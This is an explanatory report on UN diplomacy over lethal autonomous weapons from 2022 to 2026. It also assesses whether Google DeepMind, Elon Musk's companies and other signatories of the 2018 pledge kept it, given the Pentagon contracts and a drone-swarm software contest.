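Seventy states signed a joint statement on autonomous weapons in 2022. The next year, Austria and ten other countries, including Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, proposed a General Assembly resolution. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024) called it the Assembly's first resolution on these weapons. The resolution asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect governments' views and report on them.

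The report came out in the summer of 2024. It drew on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries and another 33 from the Red Cross and civil society groups, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025), a handbook for a student simulation of the UN, reproduces the official text, which summarises the submissions "without prejudice to their individual positions", so governments did not give up their positions by contributing. Klare (2024), in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, reports that many governments and organisations complained in their submissions that the Geneva group had made no notable progress in years. Some also said it had neglected the ethics of letting machines kill people.

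The 2024 resolution responded to the second complaint with informal consultations, open to every UN member, on matters that the Geneva group had not discussed in detail. Kmentt told Klare he regretted that the final text allowed only two days for them and did not focus more explicitly on writing international rules. The consultations took place in May 2025, and 96 states attended, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). About as many usually attend in Geneva, so opening the consultations to every UN member did not produce a much bigger meeting, although some of those present may have been countries left out of the Geneva group. Kmentt credits the consultations with giving the group's chair a wider range of views to draw on.

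The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, ordered less than either of its predecessors. It "encourages States to conduct further exchanges" but sets no date or place for them. It also calls on the CCW parties to work towards completing their elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots considered this approach modest and was disappointed that the sponsors had not asked for negotiations to start at once.

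The Geneva group completed the elements in September 2026. The resolution seems to deserve little credit for that, because the group's 2023 mandate already required it to finish that year. Future negotiations would have been a better test of the Assembly's influence, and in November the CCW parties declined to promise any.

A fourth resolution reached the First Committee in late October 2026, shortly before that conference, and received 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. No vote in the full Assembly had been reported by 5 December, so the 163 should be compared with the 156 votes in committee the year before, not the 164 in the full Assembly.

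### Has support grown?

The full Assembly's votes in favour rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024, probably mostly because more members voted. The voting record in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) shows that 26 members did not vote that December. A year later, only nine did not vote. Among the states that did vote, support was very broad from the start and has stayed about the same, at 91 per cent in 2023, 90 per cent in 2024 and 93 per cent in 2025. The committee figures fell for two years and then recovered.

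Some of the states with the most advanced weapons changed their votes. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) records that the United States, Britain and France voted yes. In December 2025, the United States voted no, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Israel went from abstaining to voting no.

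The clearest public explanation for the American change concerns a companion resolution on military AI in general. That resolution asked for little more than a three-day meeting, and the United States had supported a similar one in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's warning about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" and connects it to President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI. The same reasoning could easily apply to autonomous weapons, but the delegation was not discussing the autonomous weapons resolution.

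The new administration seems to have turned against UN arms-control texts in general, more than against this one. On the same day, the United States also opposed a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space, which only Israel joined it in voting against, and one calling for human control over AI in nuclear command systems. The United States had not supported a treaty even when it voted yes earlier, and had resisted one in Geneva under presidents of both parties. By 2025 it would no longer endorse even a resolution that left the work in Geneva, where it had a veto.

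India moved in the other direction, from voting no in 2023 to abstaining in 2024. In 2025 it was not listed as opposing or abstaining, so it either voted yes or did not vote. The same is true of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Ukraine, which all abstained in 2024. Poland abstained in both 2024 and 2025. Ukraine was at war with Russia and the other European countries had reason to fear Russia, which may explain why they hesitated over a resolution critical of weapons they might need. China abstained in all three years.

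A vote for these resolutions doesn't reliably show that a state would accept a treaty. Even the count of 130 states that have at some point supported a binding instrument is well below the number that voted for the resolutions. The sponsors won large majorities partly by asking for little. By comparison, on the day the 2025 resolution passed, the Assembly voted 119 to 45, with 12 abstentions, for a resolution urging states to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which is an outright ban.

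### The 2026 deadline

On 5 October 2023 Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, jointly called for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2023) reported that Guterres wanted states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument". States would have had about three years to agree to negotiate, settle the wording and adopt the treaty.

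The deadline became less specific as it approached. At a briefing in New York in October 2025, delegates still recalled it as the end of 2026 for a finished treaty, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* (2025), a report from the UN's disarmament office. But the Assembly's resolution that December noted only the Secretary-General's calls "to commence negotiations", without a date. By November 2026, the Associated Press story in Newsday gave 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. Governments missed both versions of the deadline. Guterres had no power to enforce it, and he leaves office at the end of the year.

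The two-tier treaty he wanted would ban autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal under conditions, which might limit what they attack, where they operate and for how long. The ban could plausibly cover a drone released over a town to kill anyone who appears to be armed. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles would more likely remain legal, perhaps with a sailor required to supervise it.

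The two-tier approach has wide support, partly because it leaves open where the line between the tiers should be, so governments can endorse it whether they want a substantial ban or almost none. The 2025 resolution reaffirms that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. A ban on only those weapons would add nothing to existing law. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) calls for the ban to cover every autonomous weapon designed for use against people, and criticises the draft in Geneva for not dealing with them.

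### A treaty without the military powers

Supporters of a treaty can get around the veto by negotiating outside the CCW, which has worked for two other kinds of weapon. In 1996 the CCW parties tightened their rules on landmines but could not agree on a ban. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and in 1997 they adopted a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Norway's Oslo Process produced a similar ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosives over an area, after the CCW parties failed in 2006 to agree to negotiate one.

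The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions forbid their members to use, make, stockpile or transfer these weapons. About 160 states belong to the landmine treaty and roughly 110 to the cluster munitions treaty, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither.

The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions were still useful. Members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and for years few governments used such mines openly. The war in Ukraine has since put both treaties under strain. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines, both armies have fired cluster munitions, and in 2023 the United States began supplying them to Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. That December the Assembly still voted to promote the treaty, by 159 to 1 with 19 abstentions, and only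 Russia voted against. The treaty remains popular, but its popularity does not help a government that expects to be invaded by a neighbour outside it.

The nuclear ban treaty, which Kmentt helped create, is an example of another approach. The Assembly itself convened the negotiations by majority vote. By October 2025 the treaty had 74 parties, none of which had nuclear weapons.

A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would probably have a similar gap. The United States, Russia, China, Israel, Iran and Türkiye all make armed drones, and in 2025 each voted against the Assembly's resolution or abstained. Persuading them by example would also be harder than with landmines. Mines are old technology that rich armies can often replace with something else, while these governments expect autonomy to give them an advantage. Use of an autonomous weapon may also be harder to prove than use of a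 banned mine, because a photograph may not show whether a drone chose its own target.

There is still a reasonable case for pursuing a treaty. If Kmentt is right that these weapons will be cheap and widely sold, a treaty could do some good by binding the likely buyers. It could stop their armies and police from acquiring the weapons and their companies from making parts, and it would leave exporters with fewer customers. It would do much more if Britain, France and Germany joined. All three voted for the 2024 resolution, but that did not commit them to joining a treaty. A treaty with only the states now pushing for one would do little about a war between major powers, where the arms race that the 2015 letter warned of would matter most.

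Campaigners advocate this route most openly. In its August 2026 paper, Stop Killer Robots told governments that starting negotiations mattered more than where they held them, that one year would be enough, and that if some states refused, the others should go ahead. It also pointed out that a conference called by a majority of the CCW's parties would be open to states outside the convention.

Governments have been more cautious. Austria, Brazil and the five other countries that pushed hardest before the November conference still asked for a protocol inside the CCW. Kmentt told Klare in 2024 that the Geneva talks must move to treaty negotiations as soon as possible, and that forums such as the Assembly were needed "in addition to this" to build momentum.

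## Did Google DeepMind keep its pledge?

Google DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, is the best-known organisation that signed the 2018 pledge, and its owner, Google, now sells its models to the Pentagon. Nobody has shown that DeepMind has built a weapon that kills without human authorisation. But Google has withdrawn its own promise not to build weapons, and in April 2026 it agreed to supply DeepMind's models for classified military work under a contract that does not firmly exclude autonomous weapons. Whether DeepMind has broken its pledge depends mostly on what it means to "support" such weapons.

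### The terms of the 2014 sale

Demis Hassabis and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner quotes Hassabis as saying that under the agreement "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Turner was a research scientist at DeepMind who resigned in June 2026, so he is a party to the dispute he describes. TIME also reports that Hassabis insisted on the clause.

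The 2014 clause was much broader than the later pledge, since it would have kept armies from using DeepMind's software for office work such as payroll as well as in drones. But after the sale, Google owned the company it had made the promise to, and TIME found that the protection quietly disappeared over several corporate restructurings.

Hassabis also tried to place DeepMind under a semi-independent board. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused, according to Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). Hassabis later told his biographer that he had first wanted safeguards that did not depend on trusting anyone, but had since decided to earn trust inside Google so that he would be "at the table" when a safety issue came up.

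### Two promises in 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help find targets. Google worked on it under contract. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking Pichai to cancel the contract, and that dozens resigned the next month. After these protests, Google said it would not renew the contract.

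On 7 June 2018 Pichai published AI Principles that included a list of applications Google would not pursue. The list ruled out AI for weapons whose main purpose or use is to injure people or "directly facilitate" injury. It also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, technology likely to cause overall harm, and anything whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. Greene (2018), the head of Google's cloud business, wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* that Google would not support the use of AI for weaponised systems.

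Pichai said Google would go on working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). But Google dropped a bid for a $10 billion contract that year, a decision Turner attributes to the principles.

Six weeks after Google published the principles, DeepMind and its three founders signed the pledge, while Google itself did not. Google's principles covered more weapons than the pledge, because they also ruled out those that people control. Developing a missile that uses AI to home in on a building chosen by an officer would probably have broken Google's principles but not DeepMind's promise. The pledge, however, covers trade in autonomous weapons and "support" for them, as well as their design and deployment. Google's principles were company policy, so it could change them at any time, but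 doing so would not release DeepMind from its separate promise.

### What Google deleted in 2025

Google rewrote its AI principles on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, announced the new principles in the Google blog post *Responsible AI*. Google replaced the list of applications it would not pursue with three "core tenets" about bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. It would now judge each project by whether the benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks", and would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The post mentions neither weapons nor the deleted list.

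The old rule required a manager to refuse a request for software to guide a weapon against people, but the new one lets the manager accept after estimating how many lives the weapon might save and how many it might take. Google also said it would consider whether a project needed custom research or only widely available general-purpose technology. That distinction may matter more than the tenets, because the company's main product for the Pentagon is Gemini, the same family of models it sells to other customers.

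Hassabis and Manyika gave two reasons for the revision. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people used and many organisations developed. Countries were also competing to lead in AI, and the two men believed that democracies should lead and that companies sharing democratic values should help governments with national security. Hassabis went further that April, telling TIME that the world had become much more dangerous and that no one could still assume democratic values would win (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*).

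This is a serious argument for working with the armed forces of democracies. Unlike a technology company, an elected government answers to voters and courts for how it uses force. If the best laboratories refuse to help, that government may fall behind a rival or buy from a less careful supplier. Turner replies that even someone who accepts all of this need not give the Pentagon everything it asks for. A company could supply logistics, intelligence analysis and missile defence and still refuse to let its models choose human targets.

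The argument also gives DeepMind little reason to consider itself released from the pledge. The signatories made it partly because they feared an arms race, so it is hard to treat rivalry between states as a new circumstance that cancels the pledge.

"Our values and our intent has not changed," Hassabis said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), and he told TIME that the fundamental principle had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner answered that principles are meant to bind people in advance, so that they cannot argue their way around them later. The 2018 principles did contain a test like the one Hassabis described for risky projects in general, so he had a point. But weapons had a separate entry with no such test, and Google deleted that entry.

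Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, said he was "very disappointed". He speculated that the company feared the Trump administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons, though he said he had no inside information.

### The classified agreement

Google already had military customers when it rewrote the principles. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Google supplies AI tools to the Israeli military and to leading weapons manufacturers under Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract with Israel. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million. The Next Web reported that by April 2026 Gemini was available to three million Pentagon personnel on unclassified systems.

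In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept terms that allowed "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared it a risk to the military supply chain. Google seemed undecided for a while. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a Pentagon contest to build drone swarms, which showed that it could still turn down a project that was plainly about weapons. Turner writes that senior managers assured him through March that Google would not accept the "any lawful use" terms.

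On Monday 27 April, hundreds of employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. In the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, they listed lethal autonomous weapons among the harms they feared and warned that "such uses may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". According to Tom's Hardware, Google amended its Pentagon contract the same day, extending Gemini to classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

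In the contract, the parties say that they do not intend Google's system for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons, including target selection, and that it "should not be used for" either without "appropriate human oversight and control". But the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

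Legal experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research institute, said that if a safeguard in the model stopped the government from doing something lawful, Google would have to remove it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, judged from the available evidence that the agreement was "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's. Both were comparing contracts that the public has seen only in part.

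The sentence's wording supports the experts' view. "Should not" states an expectation, whereas "shall not" would have created a duty. "Appropriate" is undefined, and it also appears in the Pentagon phrase that many governments in Geneva considered too weak. The sentence also allows autonomous weapons as long as the oversight is appropriate. The word "lawful" does not exclude them either, because no treaty bans them. DeepMind pledged to hold itself to a higher standard while there were no laws against them, but its owner has now agreed to let existing law set the limit.

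An analyst might ask Gemini to rank suspected rocket crews by how soon they are likely to fire. If an officer studies the list and chooses which crews to strike, the pledge does not cover the weapon. If drones attack each crew as soon as it reaches the top of the list, Gemini is selecting targets for an autonomous weapon. Google probably could not tell the two cases apart. Turner guesses that the company installs servers on a military network with no connection back to its own.

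Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military. A company spokesperson said it remained committed to the consensus that AI should not be used for autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight. That commitment is close to the wording of the contract, but weaker than DeepMind's 2018 pledge that the decision to take a life should never be delegated to a machine.

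### Why the staff lost this time

In 2018 Google's employees had stopped Project Maven within months. In 2026 they had fewer signatures, a little over 600 at first and about 1,000 by early May, compared with several thousand in 2018. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened the staff's position and that Google had since made organising harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and others had accepted similar terms, and it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

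Turner had instead focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed the pledge as an individual. Turner thought Google would hardly notice if a hundred engineers left but would find it hard to lose Dean. He and about 250 colleagues petitioned Dean to stop any deal that crossed their red lines. In March Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and his signing made some officials more reluctant to rely on Google, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. The staff may therefore have delayed the agreement, but they did not prevent it.

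Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal to require human control over each engagement and have a neutral auditor check compliance. He sent it to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who passed him on to more junior colleagues and never gave him an answer.

After the agreement, on 5 May, some DeepMind employees asked Google to recognise two trade unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, as representatives of about 1,000 staff tied to the London office. They wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore its deleted promise on weapons, create an independent ethics body, and let staff refuse work on moral grounds. The union said 98 per cent of those voting had backed the bid. But Nolan (2026) explains in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that only the union's members at DeepMind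 had voted, so the figure does not measure opinion across the laboratory.

DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks did not satisfy the staff. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing a WIRED article, reports that on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which rules on such disputes in Britain, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

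A Google director resigned over the contracts in June, according to Collins's *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026). Turner's last day was 9 June. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had worked on routing power through the electrical grid, resigned in October over the contracts with the US and Israel. The BBC found several more who had left or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

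Dean's departure is harder to interpret. He left on 5 August to found a company with several colleagues. Turner wrote that Dean had honoured his pledge by leaving, but acknowledged that no public information connects the decision to the Pentagon. Dean spoke of the fun and freedom of a start-up. On the same day, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman. Fortune (2026) described a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts" at the laboratory, alongside delayed models and other departures, but did not report that the fight was the reason for Hassabis's move.

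### Which of these acts breach the pledge?

The table treats the supply of Gemini as DeepMind's act because DeepMind builds Gemini, even if another part of Google sells it. Google signed the military contracts and DeepMind signed the pledge, so one could argue that DeepMind has not broken it. That defence would have been fairly good in 2018, when DeepMind was mainly a research laboratory, but it is weak now that DeepMind makes the product. The table uses the three readings set out earlier, under which a breach means building an autonomous weapon (narrow), knowingly supplying parts or models for one (middle), or supporting any military work that leads to one (broad).

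| Act | Narrow reading | Middle reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google deletes its list of banned applications, 2025 | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military under Project Nimbus | No breach shown | No breach shown | Breach if DeepMind's technology helps lead to an autonomous weapon |
| Google supplies Gemini on unclassified Pentagon systems | No breach shown | No breach shown | Breach if the work helps lead to an autonomous weapon |
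| Google supplies Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose, 2026 | No breach shown | Breach if DeepMind knows that such a weapon uses Gemini, which nobody has shown | Probable breach, since the Pentagon wants such weapons and the terms leave room for them |

Turner thinks the 2025 revision and the classified agreement both appear to violate the pledge. He seems to be wrong about the revision, because a company that lifts its own ban has not yet built or supplied anything, and the ban was Google's promise, not DeepMind's. It is fair to criticize Google for withdrawing that promise, and Hassabis for helping to announce the change.

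His case against the classified agreement is better. He answers the defence that the contract merely fails to prohibit autonomous weapons by saying that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". Courts sometimes reason similarly, treating people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. But that reasoning applies only if the fact is true, and no public evidence shows that an autonomous weapon uses Gemini. A DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Fortune that models like Gemini were still too slow and too large to run on a drone. That makes it unlikely for now that a drone carries Gemini on board, though a model on a distant server could still choose the targets.

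The middle reading fits the pledge's text best, and on that reading the charge is therefore unproven. It will probably stay unproven even if it is true, because the uses are classified. DeepMind has still put its promise at risk, because Google gave up its right to refuse. A signatory that intends never to support such weapons needs to be able to find out what a customer is doing and to refuse.

Hassabis also signed as an individual, and he ran DeepMind when Google made the agreement. It is not publicly known whether he approved it, resisted it or was overruled. Turner infers from the lack of binding limits that neither Dean nor Hassabis used much leverage. That inference is weak, because the Pentagon was demanding the same terms from every supplier and Google might have signed even if both men had threatened to leave. Turner's claim that Hassabis's position at Google had little visible effect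 is better supported. The best evidence against it is the withdrawal from the drone contest, but nobody has reported that Hassabis was responsible for that decision.

DeepMind was still the first organisation on the Future of Life Institute's list in November 2025, nine months after Google dropped its own ban, and Turner still counted it among the signatories in mid-2026. Neither DeepMind nor Hassabis is known to have reaffirmed the pledge or withdrawn from it, though a statement may exist that attracted little notice. Dean, by contrast, publicly repeated his opposition to lethal autonomous weapons in 2026, before the agreement.

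Turner argues that a signatory at Google has three honest options: explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, explain why they no longer stand by it, or quit. The pledge does not mention resignation, and on the narrow and middle readings a signatory could stay in good conscience unless they learned that such a weapon was using their work. But asking for an explanation is reasonable on any reading. Hassabis could say how much human control he thinks the pledge requires, and whether he still considers himself bound by it, without revealing anything about the contract.

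## Did Elon Musk and the other signatories stay out of weapons work?

Elon Musk signed the 2015 letter, the 2017 founders' letter and the 2018 pledge. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that two of his companies, the rocket maker SpaceX and the AI developer xAI, had entered a Pentagon contest to build software for commanding drone swarms. Whether that breaks his pledge depends partly on details the Pentagon has not published. Most of the other signatories have not been accused of breaking theirs, often because they were unlikely to be asked to build weapons.

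### The drone-swarm contest

The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys technology from commercial companies for the Pentagon, announced the contest on 13 January in *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). It offered up to $100 million in awards and ran the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of US Special Operations Command.

A drone needs at least one trained operator for all but the simplest tasks, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026). The Pentagon wants software that turns a spoken or typed order in plain English into a plan and instructions for each machine. One person without special training could then command a mixed group of aircraft, boats and ground vehicles.

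Companies had 12 days to apply, and those selected had to be ready to start testing within 10 days. Any company that failed a stage was eliminated, and no new ones could join later. The Defense Innovation Unit promised companies that performed well immediate follow-on contracts, which could be worth more than the prizes.

Manson's Bloomberg report naming Musk's companies, *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*, described a contest with five phases over six months. The first phase involved only software, and later ones would use real vehicles. The Pentagon's description of the later stages includes "target-related awareness and sharing" and, finally, "launch to termination". The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* takes this to include attacking the target. "Launch to termination" could mean only managing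 a flight from take-off to its end, but an expendable attack drone's flight ends with the strike. One of the officials in charge said at the contest's launch that the work would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness of these systems". The contest is therefore for weapons software, regardless of whether people or machines choose the targets.

It is less clear who would choose them. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the autonomous warfare group, called the human "the ethical decision maker" and said this person must always understand what the system is doing and why. But someone can understand what a swarm is doing without approving each strike. The contest rules also require the software to work when jamming or terrain interrupts contact with the operator.

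One sample order in the rules, quoted by Breaking Defense, tells the vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". If the connection fails and a truck then crosses the line, the software has to decide whether the truck is a threat. The swarm is an autonomous weapon if its orders allow it to attack, but not if it can only move or send a warning.

A Pentagon video from the same week is similarly ambiguous. It shows an experiment in which one drone led three others, which struck three mock tanks within seconds. The narrator says that the lead drone "will identify what needs to be hit". However, Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a person had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. The drones were an autonomous weapon if the narrator is right but not if Auterion is, and viewers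 can't tell from the video which account is correct.

### Who entered

Manson's news about SpaceX and xAI came from unnamed people familiar with the contest. Neither company responded to Bloomberg, and Special Operations Command declined to comment. Reuters summarized the story in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* (2026) but said it could not verify the report. The report is probably right, because it is detailed, the companies could easily have denied it, and OpenAI confirmed part of what Bloomberg had learned about another bid.

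That bid came from Applied Intuition, which makes software for autonomous vehicles, with OpenAI's support. According to the bid document, OpenAI's technology would only turn a commander's instructions into digital ones. It would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. An OpenAI spokesperson said that two partner companies had included its open-source technology in their bids. Manson's sources expected SpaceX and xAI to work on the whole project. OpenAI thus accepted a narrower role than the one reported for Musk's companies, although Musk had signed the pledge and OpenAI had not. Some defence officials wanted a similar limit for every company, so that generative AI could translate orders but not control the drones.

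The data-analysis company Palantir was also selected, according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a repost of an April Bloomberg report. Anthropic applied but was not chosen. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that the company made its bid while arguing with the Pentagon over limits on military use. Anthropic had judged that the work did not cross its own red line on fully autonomous weapons.

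Google was selected too, but told the government on 11 February that it was withdrawing. It officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but records seen by Bloomberg show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Several employees who had worked on the bid were disappointed. Google owns DeepMind, the only organisation on the pledge's list with a known connection to any of these bids. UAS Vision does not report that the review considered the pledge.

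On 19 November the Pentagon said it had advanced the programme and would publish the results when the contest ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The Pentagon did not name the competitors in the announcement. The six-month contest had begun ten months earlier, and the public still did not know whether SpaceX and xAI had won, lost or withdrawn.

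### Has Musk broken his promise?

Tangermann's *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms* contrasts the contest entry with both the 2017 letter and the 2018 pledge. Only the pledge matters here, because neither the 2017 letter nor the 2015 one limited what Musk's own companies could build.

At a US Air Force conference in 2020, two years after signing the pledge, Musk said that autonomous drones were the future of war, but that he was not saying he wanted this. He then wrote online that a drone fighter should be controlled remotely by a human, with autonomy to help it manoeuvre. Such an aircraft would be compatible with the pledge.

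Musk signed as an individual, so SpaceX itself has broken no promise, and xAI did not exist until 2023. But he runs SpaceX, which now owns xAI, so his promise covers what he has them build. Nobody has reported whether he approved the entry. Even if he didn't, he could have withdrawn it once Bloomberg published the story.

Nobody has shown that Musk's companies have built a weapon that kills people without human authorisation, so on the narrow reading there is no known breach. But that defence is weaker for him than it would be for a company that supplied only a speech program. His companies reportedly intended to work on the whole system, and a drone is autonomous largely because of the software that chooses its targets. If the last phase produces a swarm that selects and kills people on its own, they will have helped to build the weapon itself.

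A breach is unproven on the middle reading, which also counts knowingly supplying parts. The names of the later phases and the requirement to work without a connection suggest that the swarm may have to choose targets, but Donovan's remarks suggest that a person will remain in charge. Entering the contest was almost certainly a breach on the broad reading, even if the companies never deliver anything.

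The case against Musk is stronger than the one against DeepMind. His companies reportedly volunteered for a project whose sponsor spoke openly about lethality, while Google sold the Pentagon a general-purpose model that many other customers use.

Musk's companies have other military business that is less relevant to the pledge. SpaceX launches the Pentagon's most sensitive satellites. In 2025 xAI won a military contract worth up to $200 million, as did Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). Manson found that xAI was also recruiting engineers with security clearances. None of this shows that SpaceX or xAI has worked on an autonomous weapon.

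Musk's new role at the Pentagon may matter more. In autumn 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of automated and AI-powered weapons. McQue and Bowman (2026), in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*, raised a possible conflict of interest, reporting that SpaceX and Luckey's arms company, Anduril, could benefit from the study's recommendations. The pledge raises a separate concern, because advising the Pentagon to buy lethal autonomous weapons would be hard to describe as anything but support for them. Musk could also use such a role to argue for human control. Until his advice is public, the fairest conclusion is that he has moved far from his promise but has not been proved to have broken it.

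### What became of the organisations

The Future of Life Institute's list of organisations has about 260 entries. The eight discussed here all come from the first 70, where the better-known names are. They are a robotics company, four AI companies, a university, a federation of learned societies and a campaign group. They were chosen for variety and because their later histories are fairly easy to trace. They are not a random sample, so their record is weak evidence about the rest of the list.

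Clearpath Robotics, which makes wheeled robots for researchers and already had military customers, probably had the most to lose. It said of its own 2014 promise that it was putting its ethics ahead of possible revenue. At the launch of the 2018 pledge, its co-founder Ryan Gariepy urged governments to invest in useful machines instead of "systems whose sole use is the deployment of lethal force" (quoted by Conn).

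US Army researchers have used Clearpath's vehicles to study how robots find their way across rough ground. On the broad reading, this would be a breach if the research led to an autonomous weapon. On the middle reading, it would be a breach only if Clearpath knew that its robots were going into one. The American industrial company Rockwell Automation, which is not on the pledge's list, bought Clearpath in 2023. The pledge does not mention buyers. DeepMind was already a subsidiary when it signed, and it was expected to keep its promise. A company that becomes a subsidiary after signing can also keep its promise, but it may no longer have the power to refuse an order from its owner.

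Element AI, a Montreal company that Yoshua Bengio helped found, is a clearer case of a signatory that no longer exists to keep its pledge. The software company ServiceNow agreed to buy it in November 2020, mainly for its researchers and technology, and wound down most of Element AI's customer business. ServiceNow, which never signed the pledge, sells office and IT software to many clients, including the US military. If a former Element AI engineer worked on a weapon at ServiceNow, it would be odd to say that Element AI had broken its pledge. The engineer would have broken a promise only if they had signed as an individual.

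Three smaller AI companies on the list also lost their independence or closed. Sonos, which makes loudspeakers, bought the French voice-recognition company Snips in 2019. Sentient Technologies sold its technology and closed that same year. The advertising group WPP bought Satalia, a London company that uses AI to plan schedules and deliveries, in 2021. The pledge had no end date, but it lasted little more than a year at Snips and Sentient, for commercial reasons unrelated to weapons.

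It is hard to tell whether University College London has kept the pledge, because the list of signatories does not show who signed for the university or whether the signature covers work done under a professor's grant. Like many large British universities, it accepts research money from defence bodies, and its thousands of researchers work largely independently of one another. The European Association for Artificial Intelligence, which brings together national AI societies, has no products to sell to an army. Article 36 gives up nothing by keeping the pledge, because it campaigns for rules on autonomous weapons.

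### What became of the individuals

Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh have kept campaigning. Russell devoted one of his four BBC Reith Lectures in 2021 to AI in warfare and continued to argue for a treaty. Walsh publicly criticised Russia in 2022 over a landmine that its makers advertised as using AI, and Russia banned him from the country. Both men appear to have kept the pledge. As university professors, they may have been offered military research grants, but it is not publicly known whether either turned one down because of the pledge.

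Bengio has also stayed in research. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI systems, and much of his public work since signing has been about the danger of people losing control of AI. None of this conflicts with the pledge, though he has spent less time on the issue of autonomous weapons than Russell or Walsh.

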